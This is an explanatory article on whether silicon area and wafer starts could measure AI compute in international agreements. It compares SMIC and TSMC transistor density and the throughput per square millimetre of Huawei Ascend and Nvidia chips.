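# Silicon Area and Wafer Counts as Measures of AI Compute

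## Dies, wafers and the idea of capping AI compute by silicon

Silicon area and wafer counts are physical measures of how much computing hardware a chip industry produces. Factories build the circuits of computer chips on thin round discs of silicon called wafers. People who write rules for artificial intelligence usually measure computing power, or "compute", in calculations. They use FLOP (floating-point operations) for the total that went into training an AI system and FLOP/s for the speed of the hardware. An international agreement to limit AI could instead cap the square millimetres of AI chip that a country makes, or the number of wafers that its factories start. A square millimetre is easy to define and hard to dispute, but the number of calculations it can do depends heavily on who made it and how.

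### From wafer to finished chip

Advanced chip factories, known as fabs, work on wafers 300 mm across, with an area of about 70,700 mm². Each blank wafer that enters production counts as a wafer start, and fabs state their capacity in wafer starts per month. Over the following months, machines build the circuits in layers. For each layer, they coat the wafer with thin films, print patterns on them with light (lithography) and etch away the unwanted parts. The finished wafer carries many copies of one circuit, and a saw cuts them apart into individual dies. Testing and cutting take one to four weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates the materials in AI chips.

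A logic die, which does the calculations, becomes an AI chip only after a packaging plant mounts it beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The HBM supplies data fast enough to keep the die working, and both often sit on an interposer, a layer that carries the wiring between them. Packaging, final assembly and final testing take about eight more weeks. A chip that reaches its buyer in December may well have started as a blank wafer in the middle of the year.

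Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work well enough to sell. Epoch AI puts it at 50 to 85% for advanced processes, and larger dies have lower yields. A few more dies are lost in packaging, because a good die is discarded if the package around it fails.

### The companies and their processes

A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design. The largest is TSMC, in Taiwan, which has almost 90% of the world's leading-edge capacity according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank IFP. TSMC's customers include Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips (also called accelerators, or GPUs). Nvidia's H100 and the later H200, which has more memory, belong to the same generation. The next generation was Blackwell, followed by Rubin.

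SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes dies for the Chinese electronics company Huawei, whose Ascend chips compete with Nvidia's in China. US export controls bar Chinese firms from having such chips made abroad, so Huawei depends on what SMIC can make. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek concluded that the Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as Nvidia's H100.

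Foundries sell their manufacturing processes by generation, and each named generation, such as TSMC's N5 and N3 or SMIC's N+2, is called a process node. The names once corresponded to a length on the chip, but they no longer do. For example, TSMC makes the H200 on a process called 4N, which Epoch AI groups with the N5 family. Nodes differ mainly in how many transistors fit into a given area, and TSMC's nodes are denser than SMIC's.

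### Why count silicon at all

The general case for regulating hardware is well established. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is detectable, excludable (people can be denied access to chips), quantifiable, and made by a very concentrated supply chain. The other ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, are easy to copy. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, likewise finds that compute, as a physical asset, is easier to control verifiably than data or algorithms.

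The case for counting AI hardware at the factory is that the industry is most concentrated there. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants run. Their report contains a full draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that wants to halt the development of AI that far exceeds human ability.

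Chips are hard to locate once they leave the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of eight proposals for AI agreements, cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company but, in a search for large sites, identified the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Satellites can detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but a hundred H100s fit into a 12-metre container whose cooling units look like those on any shop or office. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore prefer to track chips along the supply chain rather than rely on finding secret data centres.

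The factories that make AI chips mostly make other chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips used about 10% of TSMC's advanced logic capacity in 2025 (elsewhere it gives about 12%). Apple alone probably took more wafers of the N3 family than all four together. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 3.4 million TSMC wafers in the 5 nm and 3 nm classes that year, or about 24 hectares of silicon, of which AI accounted for two or three. A cap on all wafer starts would mainly affect phones and laptops.

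Someone therefore has to identify which wafers are for AI chips, which can't be told from a blank wafer. Scher and colleagues think current AI chips are easy to distinguish from other chips by their large memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices. The circuits are part of the die's design, but the memory is added only at packaging. AI chips stand out most at packaging, since the same four designers took more than 90% of the output of TSMC's main advanced packaging line. A count there would include very little besides AI chips, but it would come months after the wafer start, and the wafers going through the plant at that stage carry wiring rather than processors.

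### What a wafer count leaves out

Epoch AI works out how many wafers a batch of AI chips needed by dividing the number of chips by the dies per wafer, the die yield and the packaging yield. Run backwards, with two terms added to get from dies to calculations, this gives an identity that connects a blank wafer to computing power:

compute = wafers started × dies per wafer × yield × area per die × throughput per area

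Throughput per area is a chip's peak operations per second, in a stated number format, divided by the area of its logic dies. "Compute" here means speed, in FLOP/s. "Yield" has to include packaging losses if the result is a count of finished chips.

Suppose a factory starts 1,000 wafers, fits 60 dies of 800 mm² on each, and gets a yield of 70%. That makes 42,000 good dies with a total area of 33.6 million mm², less than half of the wafers' 70.7 million mm². The rest is failed dies and the rim of each wafer, where whole rectangular dies don't fit. If each square millimetre of good die does 1.2 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format common in AI, the batch does about 40 million trillion operations per second. An H100 does 989 trillion, so the batch equals about 41,000 H100s, or 41 per wafer.

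Only some of these factors are visible from the factory floor.

| Factor | What settles it | Can an inspector at the fab establish it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wafers started | The factory's schedule | Yes, by counting |
| Dies per wafer | The layout of the design | Yes, from a patterned wafer |
| Area per die | The layout of the design | Yes, by measuring |
| Yield | Defects, and the standard a die must meet | Only from test records, and packaging losses happen later |
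| Throughput per area | The process, the circuit design and the clock speed | No |

The three units that a treaty might plausibly use each include a different number of this identity's factors, starting from the first. **Wafer starts**, the first factor alone, are the simplest to count and the furthest from what anybody cares about. In the example, raising the yield from 70% to 85% would increase compute by about a fifth without any extra wafers.

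**Good die area** is the total area of the dies that pass testing, which is the product of the first four factors. This measure removes the advantage of a factory with better yield, but it relies on test results from the factory itself.

**Node-weighted area** multiplies die area by an agreed factor for the process used to make the die. If the factor were one half for an older process and one for a newer process, a country using the older process could make two square millimetres for every one its rival made on the newer. The factor only roughly approximates throughput per area, because two designs on the same process can differ greatly in speed. The parties would also have to negotiate the factor, each knowing which value favoured it.

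The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which Scher and colleagues cite as a model for numerical caps, is a precedent for limiting a physical proxy. It limited warships by displacement, the weight of water a ship pushes aside. Displacement is an imperfect measure of fighting power, just as silicon area is of compute, but navies could declare it for each ship, and the limits were tight enough that they scrapped dozens of capital ships.

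The example also shows roughly how precise a wafer count would have to be. At 41 H100s per wafer, a data centre with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, needs about 245 wafers. IFP reports that TSMC should reach between 140,000 and 200,000 wafer starts per month on its 3 nm processes alone by the end of 2026, so 245 wafers would be less than 0.2% of one month's starts.

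### Capping production or capping the stock

A limit on silicon can apply to the chips factories make in a year or to all the chips in use. A count of factory output measures only the first. To estimate the chips in use, one has to add up past production, including from years before anyone kept count, and subtract the chips that have worn out or been scrapped. Finished chips can also sit in a warehouse. Nvidia reportedly held about 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, which counted as production but were not yet in use.

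A cap on production does not reduce existing holdings, so it favours whoever has more chips when it starts. Over time, though, it does limit the stock. If chips last five years and a country makes the same area each year, its stock settles at five years' worth of area. The compute in that stock would still grow as newer dies replaced older ones, because throughput per area tends to rise. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better chip manufacturing and faster chip designs. Under such restrictions, throughput per area, the last factor in the identity, would barely change, and area would track compute much more closely than it does now.

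The draft treaty has separate rules for existing chips and new production. Each country would have 120 days to move the chips in every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents (about 40% of one wafer, in the example above) into declared facilities and register them. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. The treaty's governing council could also limit the total yearly production of AI chips, so that countries could replace ageing hardware but not stockpile chips to use after withdrawing from the treaty.

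### What published proposals count

No published proposal for an AI agreement appears to set its limit in silicon area or wafers. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set thresholds, all in FLOP, FLOP/s or H100s. The strict limits on a training run range from 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft by Scher and colleagues to 10²⁷ FLOP in two others. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft that Andrea Miotti co-wrote, also limits AI development by compute.

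Only two of the eight include caps on chip production, where a silicon unit would fit most naturally. The draft by Scher and colleagues specifies no unit in its clause on yearly production. Elsewhere they measure hardware in H100-equivalents, because they consider the speed of a chip's operations more important than its other properties. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that countries or blocs allot quotas of high-performance chips to their own manufacturers and coordinate these quotas through an international agreement. The quotas are in chips, but wafer records would serve as evidence of compliance. Chipmakers would log every wafer batch in a tamper-proof ledger, and inspectors would check the ledger against the factory's output and shipments.

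Inspection proposals also count chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspecting fabs to confirm that each makes no more than "a maximum number of chips", and mentions silicon wafers only as a material whose supply governments might restrict. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls for a directory of who owns each AI chip. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches a reporting scheme in which fabs account for their cutting-edge AI chips and the machines that make them.

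Export limits also count chips rather than silicon area. The US rule of January 2026 that reopened sales of the H200 to China caps them at half the volume shipped to customers in the United States. CNAS (2026), the Center for a New American Security, converts the permitted mix of chips into H200-equivalents to judge the rule's effect. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that a later US draft would have attached conditions to exports of 200,000 chips or more; according to Fudan University, the government withdrew the draft before issuing it. US export law uses die area only as one term in a ratio that determines which chips need a licence, and nobody adds it up across chips.

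## How transistor density differs between SMIC and TSMC processes

Negotiators setting the factors for a node-weighted cap would need to know how much more circuitry TSMC fits into a square millimetre than SMIC does. The usual measure is transistor density, in millions of transistors per square millimetre (MTr/mm²). SMIC's N+3, which appears to be its most advanced process in production, reaches about 113 MTr/mm², slightly more than TSMC's N6, an improved version of its 7 nm process. TSMC's N5 is about a fifth denser than N+3, and its N3E, the main version of its 3 nm process, is almost twice as dense. These figures are for logic circuits only, and the gap is often smaller for the memory on the same die.

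### What sets the density of logic

A transistor is a switch. In SMIC's N+2 and N+3, and in TSMC's processes down to 3 nm, current flows through thin upright ridges of silicon called fins. A strip called the gate crosses the fins and turns the current on and off. Designers usually build chips from a library of ready-made circuits called standard cells instead of placing transistors one at a time. The cells vary in width and sit side by side in rows of fixed height.

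A cell's width depends on the gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next along the row. *IEDM 2022* (Jones, 2023), a review of TSMC's conference papers on its 3 nm processes, divides this distance into the length of the gate, the insulating spacers beside it and the electrical contact between gates. TSMC has had to shrink all three to reduce the pitch.

A cell's height depends largely on its wiring. Parallel wires run along each row at a regular spacing, the metal pitch, and the row has to be tall enough to hold them. The best source on SMIC's dimensions is *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The firm cut open a Huawei phone chip, the Kirin 9030, and measured it under an electron microscope. In the metal layer that links neighbouring cells, the wires have a pitch of 40 nm and each row has room for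 5.7 of them, which gives a cell height of 228 nm. TSMC's N5 fits six wires at a pitch of 35 nm, for a height of 210 nm.

Transistors with more fins carry more current and switch faster, but they need taller cells, so foundries often offer several cell libraries on one process. According to *The Truth of TSMC 5nm*, an analysis by the chip-industry newsletter Angstronomics, N5 reaches 137.6 MTr/mm² with two fins per transistor but only 92.3 MTr/mm² with three fins and a wider gate pitch. The average density of Nvidia's H100 is close to the lower figure, so a chip can be less dense than its process allows.

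Metal pitch alone is a poor guide to transistor density. The tightest wires in N+3 are 32.5 nm apart, closer than the 36 nm in the Panther Lake processors that Intel makes on its much newer 18A process. But Ahmad and Wagner put N+3's density 38% below that of the densest 18A cells, which implies about 184 MTr/mm² for 18A. Intel moved the power wiring to the back of the wafer, so the wires on the front don't need to be as close together.

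### The Bohr metric

Mark Bohr, then Intel's director of process architecture, formally proposed the standard density formula in 2017. In *Let's clear up the node naming mess*, he complained that companies had kept advancing their node names even when density had hardly changed. He also rejected two simpler measures. Multiplying gate pitch by metal pitch ignores cell design, and dividing a chip's total transistors by its area gives a result that depends on choices such as how much cache the designer included.

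His formula instead takes two cells that nearly every library contains and weights them roughly as typical designs use small and large cells:

density = 0.6 × (transistors in a NAND gate ÷ its area) + 0.4 × (transistors in a scan flip-flop ÷ its area)

A two-input NAND gate is a very small logic circuit with four transistors. A scan flip-flop is a much larger cell that stores one bit and helps engineers test the finished chip. Angstronomics takes the NAND gate to be three gate pitches wide, and the flip-flop to have 32 transistors in a width of 19 gate pitches. Both are one cell height tall, so the formula reduces to:

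density = (0.6 × 4/3 + 0.4 × 32/19) ÷ (gate pitch × cell height) = 1.474 ÷ (gate pitch × cell height)

With gate pitch and cell height in nanometres, the constant is 1,474,000 and the density is in MTr/mm². N+3 has a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 228 nm, so its density is 1,474,000 ÷ (57 × 228) = 113.4 MTr/mm², the figure Ahmad and Wagner give. An error of 1 nm in the gate pitch would change the result by just under 2%.

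The constant depends on how the process separates neighbouring cells. Older processes use a double diffusion break, a gap that makes each cell one gate pitch wider and lowers the constant to 1.24. This explains most of the difference in density between N7 and N6. Both have a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 240 nm, but N7 uses double breaks and N6 uses single breaks, which raise the density from 90.6 to 107.7.

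The metric leaves out memory, analog circuits, and the space that real designs need between blocks, but it is often close to the actual density of phone chips. Apple's first N5 chip had 11.8 billion transistors on about 88 mm², or 134 MTr/mm², compared with the metric's figure of 137.6 for N5.

### The processes compared

The table gives the density of the densest standard cells in each process. Ahmad and Wagner measured N+3 and N6. Angstronomics measured N5 on microscope images of an Apple chip and calculated N7 from that process's known dimensions. The N4 figure comes from WikiChip, an online reference on chips. The N3E figure comes from WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC N3, And Challenges Ahead* (2023), which worked out the cell heights from TSMC's disclosures.

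| Process | Gate pitch × cell height (nm) | Measured on a chip (MTr/mm²) | Estimated or calculated (MTr/mm²) | Stated by the maker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SMIC N+2 | 63 × 252 | | 93 | |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 × 228 | 113.4 | | 155, by Huawei's own count |
| TSMC N7 | 57 × 240 | | 90.6 | |
| TSMC N6 | 57 × 240 | 107.7 | | |
| TSMC N5 | 51 × 210 | 137.6 | | 1.7 to 1.84 times N7 |
| TSMC N4 | 51 × unknown | | 143.7 | |
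| TSMC N3E | 48 × 143 | | 215.6 | 1.6 times N5 |
| TSMC N2 | unpublished | | 240 to 290 | Over 1.15 times 3 nm, for a whole chip |

Ahmad and Wagner give N+2's cell height as 252 nm and describe N+3's gate pitch of 57 nm as a 9.5% reduction from N+2's, which must therefore have been 63 nm. N+2's first full metal layer has three wires for every two gates, and those wires work out at 42 nm apart, which also corresponds to a gate pitch of 63 nm. The formula then gives N+2 a density of 1,474,000 ÷ (63 × 252), or about 93 MTr/mm².

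The density of 93 for N+2 assumes that the process already used single diffusion breaks. With double breaks, it would be only 78. Ahmad and Wagner report that memory shrank by about 19% from N+2 to N+3, and that this was close to the theoretical shrink for logic. An increase in density from 93 to 113.4 would shrink the area of the same logic by 18%, close to the reported figure, while an increase from 78 would shrink it by 31%. This supports the density of 93, although the evidence comes from the same study as the dimensions.

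N2's density is harder to estimate because TSMC's conference paper on it contained no pitches, as Jones (2025) pointed out in *IEDM 2025*. Multiplying N3E's density by TSMC's stated gain of 1.15 gives 248. But that gain is for a whole chip, including parts that hardly shrink, so the logic probably gained more. If only the logic shrank, its density would have to rise by about 35%, to roughly 290, to produce that gain.

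The research firm TechInsights gives a higher density for N2, 313 MTr/mm². Martins and Kobylinska quote this figure in *The 2-Nanometer Process and the Performance Trap*, alongside 238 for Intel's 18A. TechInsights' 18A figure is about 30% above the 184 that follows from Ahmad and Wagner's comparison. Some of that gap may be a real disagreement, since Jones, writing on TechInsights' analysis, says that the firm used its own estimates of Intel's pitches. If the whole gap is a difference of scale, 313 corresponds to about 242 in the table. Dividing TechInsights' N2 figure by SemiAnalysis's N+3 figure would make TSMC's process seem 2.8 times as dense, but the ratio on a common scale is nearer 2.1. A treaty would have to specify both the formula and who takes the measurements.

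### How SMIC gains density without EUV

TSMC prints some of the finest layers of its advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Export controls prevent SMIC from getting EUV machines, so it relies on older deep-ultraviolet machines, which can't print lines as close together in a single exposure.

SMIC gets around this by repeated patterning. The factory prints lines at a wide spacing, coats their sides with a thin film and then removes the original lines. Each line leaves two thin walls of film, which halves the spacing. A second round halves it again. Ahmad and Wagner infer that N+3's fins start at a pitch of 128 nm and end at 32 nm. The finest wires also appear to need two rounds, while the layers above them, at 38 and 40 nm, need one. In N6, the comparable wires are about 40 nm apart and need no more than one round.

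Every extra round of patterning adds steps and another chance for layers to be misaligned. The grooves that hold N+3's finest wires are visibly narrower at the bottom than those in the layers above, which Ahmad and Wagner attribute mainly to the grooves' tight pitch and depth. Repeated patterning also lowers yield and slows the factory, according to a consultant quoted in Lapedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*

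Several of SMIC's gains come from the layout of the cell:

- **Fewer fins.** N+3's transistors have two fins each, where early processes of this kind had three or four. Cells are shorter, but each transistor drives less current. SMIC makes up for some of this with fins that are taller and narrower than N6's, which are harder to manufacture.
- **Contacts over the active gate.** A wire has to connect to each gate. Most older processes put this contact to one side, on silicon that does nothing else. N+3 places it directly above the working part of the transistor, which makes the cell shorter. N6 doesn't do this.
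- **Single diffusion breaks.** Leaving one gate pitch between cells instead of two saves width, but a transistor's behaviour then depends more on what sits next to it. SMIC has to control this in the factory and build it into the design software.

TSMC also uses two-fin cells and single breaks in N6, so N+3's small density lead comes from its shorter cell. But designers have less choice on N+3. Ahmad and Wagner found only a two-fin library in the Kirin 9030, whereas N6 also has a three-fin library for the parts of a chip that must run fastest. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* lists complexity, cost, yield risk and design constraints as drawbacks of this density.

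Although N+3 and N6 have similar density, Ahmad and Wagner conclude that N+3 doesn't match N6 in maturity or cost. Huawei's Kirin 9030 also performs poorly against the chips in current phones. Apple's low-power core outperforms Huawei's fastest core by 20% on integer work while using 1 watt instead of 4.5. Huawei's designs and Apple's use of newer TSMC processes both contribute to that gap, so it doesn't measure how N+3 compares with N6.

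### After N+3

Ahmad and Wagner describe a possible SMIC N+4 process with a gate pitch of 54 nm and a cell height of 198 nm, which would give it a density of 137.8 MTr/mm², on par with N5. To get there, SMIC could run four local wires through each cell instead of five and narrow the gap between the two types of transistor inside it. The wires between cells would have to tighten from 40 to about 35 nm, requiring two rounds of patterning for another layer. They consider each change plausible alone, but expect the combination to take longer and cost more than the move from N+2 to N+3.

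They also describe an N+5 process, which would reach 163.6 MTr/mm² and move power wiring to the back of the wafer. Both are projections based on the room for improvement in SMIC's present process, and neither is a product. Even N+5 would be about a quarter less dense than N3E, which TSMC planned to introduce in 2023. In *Optimized for Mobile and AI*, TSMC promises a later process with over 20% more logic density than N2.

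Huawei's latest phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale in September 2026, and no SMIC process newer than N+3 has been found in it. Li (2026) reported in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* that Huawei claims 55% more transistor density at the same process node. The gain comes from stacking two dies. In October, IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a Chinese news report on the first photographs of those dies, cited an analyst who identified one as N+3 logic and the other as N+2 memory.

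Huawei puts the "equivalent" density of the new chip at 238 MTr/mm², up from 155 for its predecessor, the Kirin 9030 Pro. Ahmad and Wagner explain that Huawei counts the transistors in all layers but only the area of the package footprint. The two dies are the same size, so the density per square millimetre of silicon is 119 MTr, lower than the predecessor's 155. Huawei's figure for the earlier, single-layer chip is well above the 113.4 that SemiAnalysis calculated for that chip's process, so Huawei and SemiAnalysis are evidently not counting the same thing.

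TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025), an independent teardown of the Kirin 9030, also finds that N+3 is significantly less scaled than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry group, at the government's direction. If so, a factor agreed for "SMIC N+3" would also have to cover other companies' versions of the process.

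### Memory shrinks less than logic

Much of a modern die is SRAM, the fast memory that holds data close to the circuits using it. A standard SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. Bohr excluded SRAM from his formula because the amount varies so much between chips, and he asked foundries to publish the SRAM cell size separately.

SRAM shrank along with logic for a long time, but it now lags behind. From N5 to N3E, TSMC's logic became 1.56 times as dense, while the SRAM cell stayed the same size. N3B, the first version of TSMC's 3 nm process, improved SRAM density by only about 5%. The gap was smaller from N7 to N5, when logic became 1.52 times as dense by Angstronomics' measurements and the SRAM cell shrank from 0.027 to 0.021 µm², making it 1.29 times as dense.

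Logic kept shrinking because engineers could still rearrange its cells, for example by removing fins. An SRAM cell's layout was already highly optimised for its single function, so these techniques can't shrink it much further.

SMIC is closer to TSMC's newest process in memory density than in logic density. Ahmad and Wagner estimate the densest SRAM cell in SMIC's N+3 at 0.026 µm², slightly smaller than that of TSMC's N7. They didn't find this cell in their cross-sections, so they calculated its size from a larger type they measured. TSMC's N3E has 1.9 times the logic density of N+3 but only 1.24 times the memory density.

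Suppose a die on N+3 is half logic and half SRAM by area. The same circuits on N3E would need 0.5 ÷ 1.9 of the area for the logic plus 0.5 ÷ 1.24 for the SRAM, or about two thirds in total. N3E's overall density advantage is then 1.5 times, rather than the 1.9 times given by the Bohr metric. This matters particularly for AI chips because AI processors use large amounts of cache, as Bits&Chips' *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC* notes.

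Cell sizes also overstate how much memory fits on a die, because SRAM cells need surrounding circuits to read and write data. Ahmad and Wagner measured 25.5 mebibits per square millimetre in the Kirin 9030's system-level cache, one of the two largest caches on the chip. That is 66% of what the cells alone would allow. TSMC's *Logic* research page gives about 38 megabits per square millimetre for the densest SRAM block on N2, and a 2 nm design that TSMC presented at the VLSI Symposium (2026) has 37.4. By these figures, N2 holds roughly one and a half times as much memory per square millimetre as N+3. For logic, the ratio is more than two.

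### Why foundries' own figures differ

Foundries usually announce how much denser a process is than the previous one, not its absolute density. TSMC's "chip density" is for a mixed chip, which SemiWiki, a chip-industry forum, describes as 50% logic, 30% SRAM and 20% analog circuits. Analog circuits, which handle continuous signals, hardly shrink, and neither does SRAM. With those shares, if the move from N5 to N3E makes logic 1.56 times denser, the whole chip would become only about 1.22 times denser.

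Reporters often confuse the two. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep dive details about its cutting edge 2nm process node* (2024) described N2's gain of 1.15 times as "transistor density". Martins and Kobylinska warn against this confusion.

Foundries' logic figures can instead overstate density. TSMC said that N5 had about 1.8 times the logic density of N7, and analysts calculated a density of 171 MTr/mm² from this. Angstronomics later measured 137.6 MTr/mm². TSMC had based its ratio on the area of one Arm processor core laid out on each process. A designer can make such a core smaller by letting it run more slowly, so the ratio depends on which layouts the foundry chooses to compare.

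A single conversion factor between N+3 and N5 would be fairly easy to defend, because N+3 has about 0.82 times the logic density of N5 and 0.81 times its memory density. Against N3E, the ratios are 0.53 for logic and 0.81 for memory, so negotiators would have to agree how much of an AI die is memory to settle on a value in between.

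## Computing throughput per square millimetre in real AI chips

Throughput per square millimetre in real AI chips is not closely proportional to transistor density, which makes density an imperfect basis for node weights. Nvidia's H100 does about 1.2 trillion operations per second on each square millimetre of its logic die. That is three times as many as its predecessor, the A100, although the H100's process is only about 1.5 times as dense. Huawei's original Ascend 910 was made on almost the same process as the A100, yet its compute die did nearly twice as many operations per second on each square millimetre.

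### Eight chips on one scale

A chip does more operations per second on shorter numbers, so chips must be compared using the same number format. The table below uses peak rates for 16-bit numbers, which all eight chips support, in TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second). These are "dense" rates, which exclude a shortcut for matrices with many zeros that doubles the speed Nvidia can advertise. The area includes only the compute dies, not memory, interposers or separate input/output (I/O) dies. US export rules use a similar ratio, called performance density, but define its terms differently.

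Only some of the die areas are firm. Nvidia (2022) gives 814 mm² for the H100, and a magazine article on the digital newsstand Readly (2024) gives 826 mm² for the A100. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives 456 mm² for the original Ascend 910, citing a technical paper on the chip. The 666 mm² figure for the 910B comes from a die photograph described in *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* (Tom's Hardware). Epoch AI puts the 910C at two dies of about 665 mm² each and the Ascend 950 at two of about 400 mm² each.

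Nvidia describes the size of the B200 and Rubin dies only as the reticle limit, the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* takes this to mean somewhat over 800 mm² for each of the B200's two dies. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* estimates that each of Rubin's two dies is around 800 mm².

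The speeds are mostly better documented. CSET gives them for the 910, 910B, A100 and H100, and Nvidia gives 4,000 TFLOPS for Rubin. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reports 300,000 TFLOPS for a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs, or 781 per chip. *Ascend 910*, Lockwood's reference page on Huawei's AI chips, quotes 547 TFLOPS from Huawei's white paper for the fastest Ascend 950.

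The B200's speed is inferred from comparisons with other chips. According to valley.town's *Vera Rubin Decoded Pt. 2*, Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as Blackwell at 16-bit precision, which implies 2,500 TFLOPS for the B200. Patel and colleagues' rule of thumb, that a 910C has a third of a Blackwell chip's performance, implies about 2,300 TFLOPS.

| Chip | Process | Peak TFLOPS | Logic die area (mm²) | TFLOPS per mm² | Range |
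| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ascend 910 | TSMC N7+ | 320 | 456 | 0.70 | 0.56–0.70 |
| Ascend 910B | SMIC N+2 or TSMC 7 nm | 400 | 666 | 0.60 | 0.42–0.60 |
| Ascend 910C | SMIC N+2 or TSMC 7 nm | 781 | 2 × 665 (estimate) | 0.59 | 0.59–0.60 |
| Ascend 950 | SMIC N+3 | 547 | 2 × 400 (estimate) | 0.68 | 0.53–0.68 |
| Nvidia A100 | TSMC N7 | 312 | 826 | 0.38 | |
| Nvidia H100 | TSMC 4N | 989 | 814 | 1.22 | 0.98–1.22 |
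| Nvidia B200 | TSMC 4NP | 2,500 (estimate) | 2 × 800 (estimate) | 1.6 | 1.4–1.6 |
| Nvidia Rubin | TSMC N3P | 4,000 | 2 × 800 (estimate) | 2.5 | 2.3–2.5 |

The ranges cover slower versions of the same chip and competing ratings. For example, TechInsights rates the original 910 at 256 TFLOPS, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives up to 800 for the 910C. The lower figures for the B200 and Rubin are based on dies of 858 mm², the maximum given in the Readly article. The ranges for the 910C and 950 don't account for possible errors in Epoch AI's area estimates. If an area estimate is 5% too low, the throughput per area is about 5% too high.

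### The Ascend 910 and the A100

Almost all of an AI chip's 16-bit throughput comes from matrix units, arrays of small circuits that multiply numbers and add up the results. TechInsights says the original Ascend 910 has 32 cores, each able to do 4,096 multiplications and 4,096 additions per clock cycle. That makes 262,144 operations per cycle for the whole chip, or 575 per square millimetre. The A100 has 108 cores, which Nvidia calls streaming multiprocessors (SMs), and each does 2,048 operations per cycle. That makes 268 operations per cycle per square millimetre.

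The 910 needs a clock speed of about 1.2 GHz to reach 320 TFLOPS, while the A100's rating corresponds to 1.4 GHz. Huawei's lead in throughput per area is therefore 1.9 times, rather than the 2.1 times it would be at equal clock speeds. A little of this lead comes from the 910's N7+ process, a somewhat denser version of the A100's N7 that prints a few layers with EUV. None of it comes from higher power, since TechInsights gives 310 watts for the 910 and the A100 draws 400.

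Most of the difference comes from what each company put on the die. The A100 can do the 64-bit calculations common in scientific simulation, at up to 19.5 TFLOPS, whereas the 910's cores handle only 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. The A100 also has its I/O circuits on the main die, while Huawei put most of the 910's on a second die of 168 mm², probably made on an older and cheaper process. Counting that die would cut the 910's figure from 0.70 to 0.51 TFLOPS per mm², or 1.4 times the A100's. Using TechInsights' lower speed rating as well would shrink the 910's lead to about 9%.

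Even on the 910's compute die, the 32 AI cores take up only 40% of the area, or 182 mm², based on CSET's figure of 5.7 mm² per core. The rest includes shared cache, memory interfaces, the on-chip network, video decoders and 16 general-purpose Arm processor cores. The matrix units take up less than 40%, because each AI core also contains a vector unit (for operations on individual elements) and local memory.

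The 910's peak speed translated into performance on at least one training task. In clusters of 512 chips, it achieved about 90% of the A100's score on a standard test of training an image-recognition network, according to TechInsights. That test is narrow, and CSET judges that the 910 fell short of the A100 in practice.

### From the A100 to the H100

Throughput per area is the product of three quantities:

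throughput per area = transistors per mm² × operations per transistor per cycle × cycles per second

The A100 has 54.2 billion transistors and the H100 has 80 billion on a slightly smaller die, so density rose by a factor of 1.5, from 66 to 98 million transistors per mm². The densest standard cells of N5 are denser than those of N7 by almost exactly the same factor, although both chips average only about 70% of the density those cells allow.

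The other two factors come from Nvidia's own breakdown. The H100 has 132 active SMs, 22% more than the A100, and each SM does twice as much 16-bit matrix work per cycle. The H100 therefore does 2.4 times as many operations per cycle with 1.5 times as many transistors, or 1.65 times as much work per transistor. Its clock is about 1.3 times as fast. Multiplying the three factors, 1.5, 1.65 and 1.3, gives the total of 3.2.

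On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, density accounts for about 35% of the gain, the faster clock for 22%, and more matrix work per transistor for the remaining 43%. TechInsights' *Nvidia Hopper Leaps Ahead* attributes the change inside the SM to a doubling of the multiply units, which increased power only modestly.

The faster clock depended on a higher power limit. The A100 draws up to 400 watts and the H100 up to 700, so throughput per watt rose only 1.8-fold. Nvidia also credits TSMC's 4N process with allowing higher frequencies and better performance per watt. A factor based on density alone would therefore miss part of what the process contributed.

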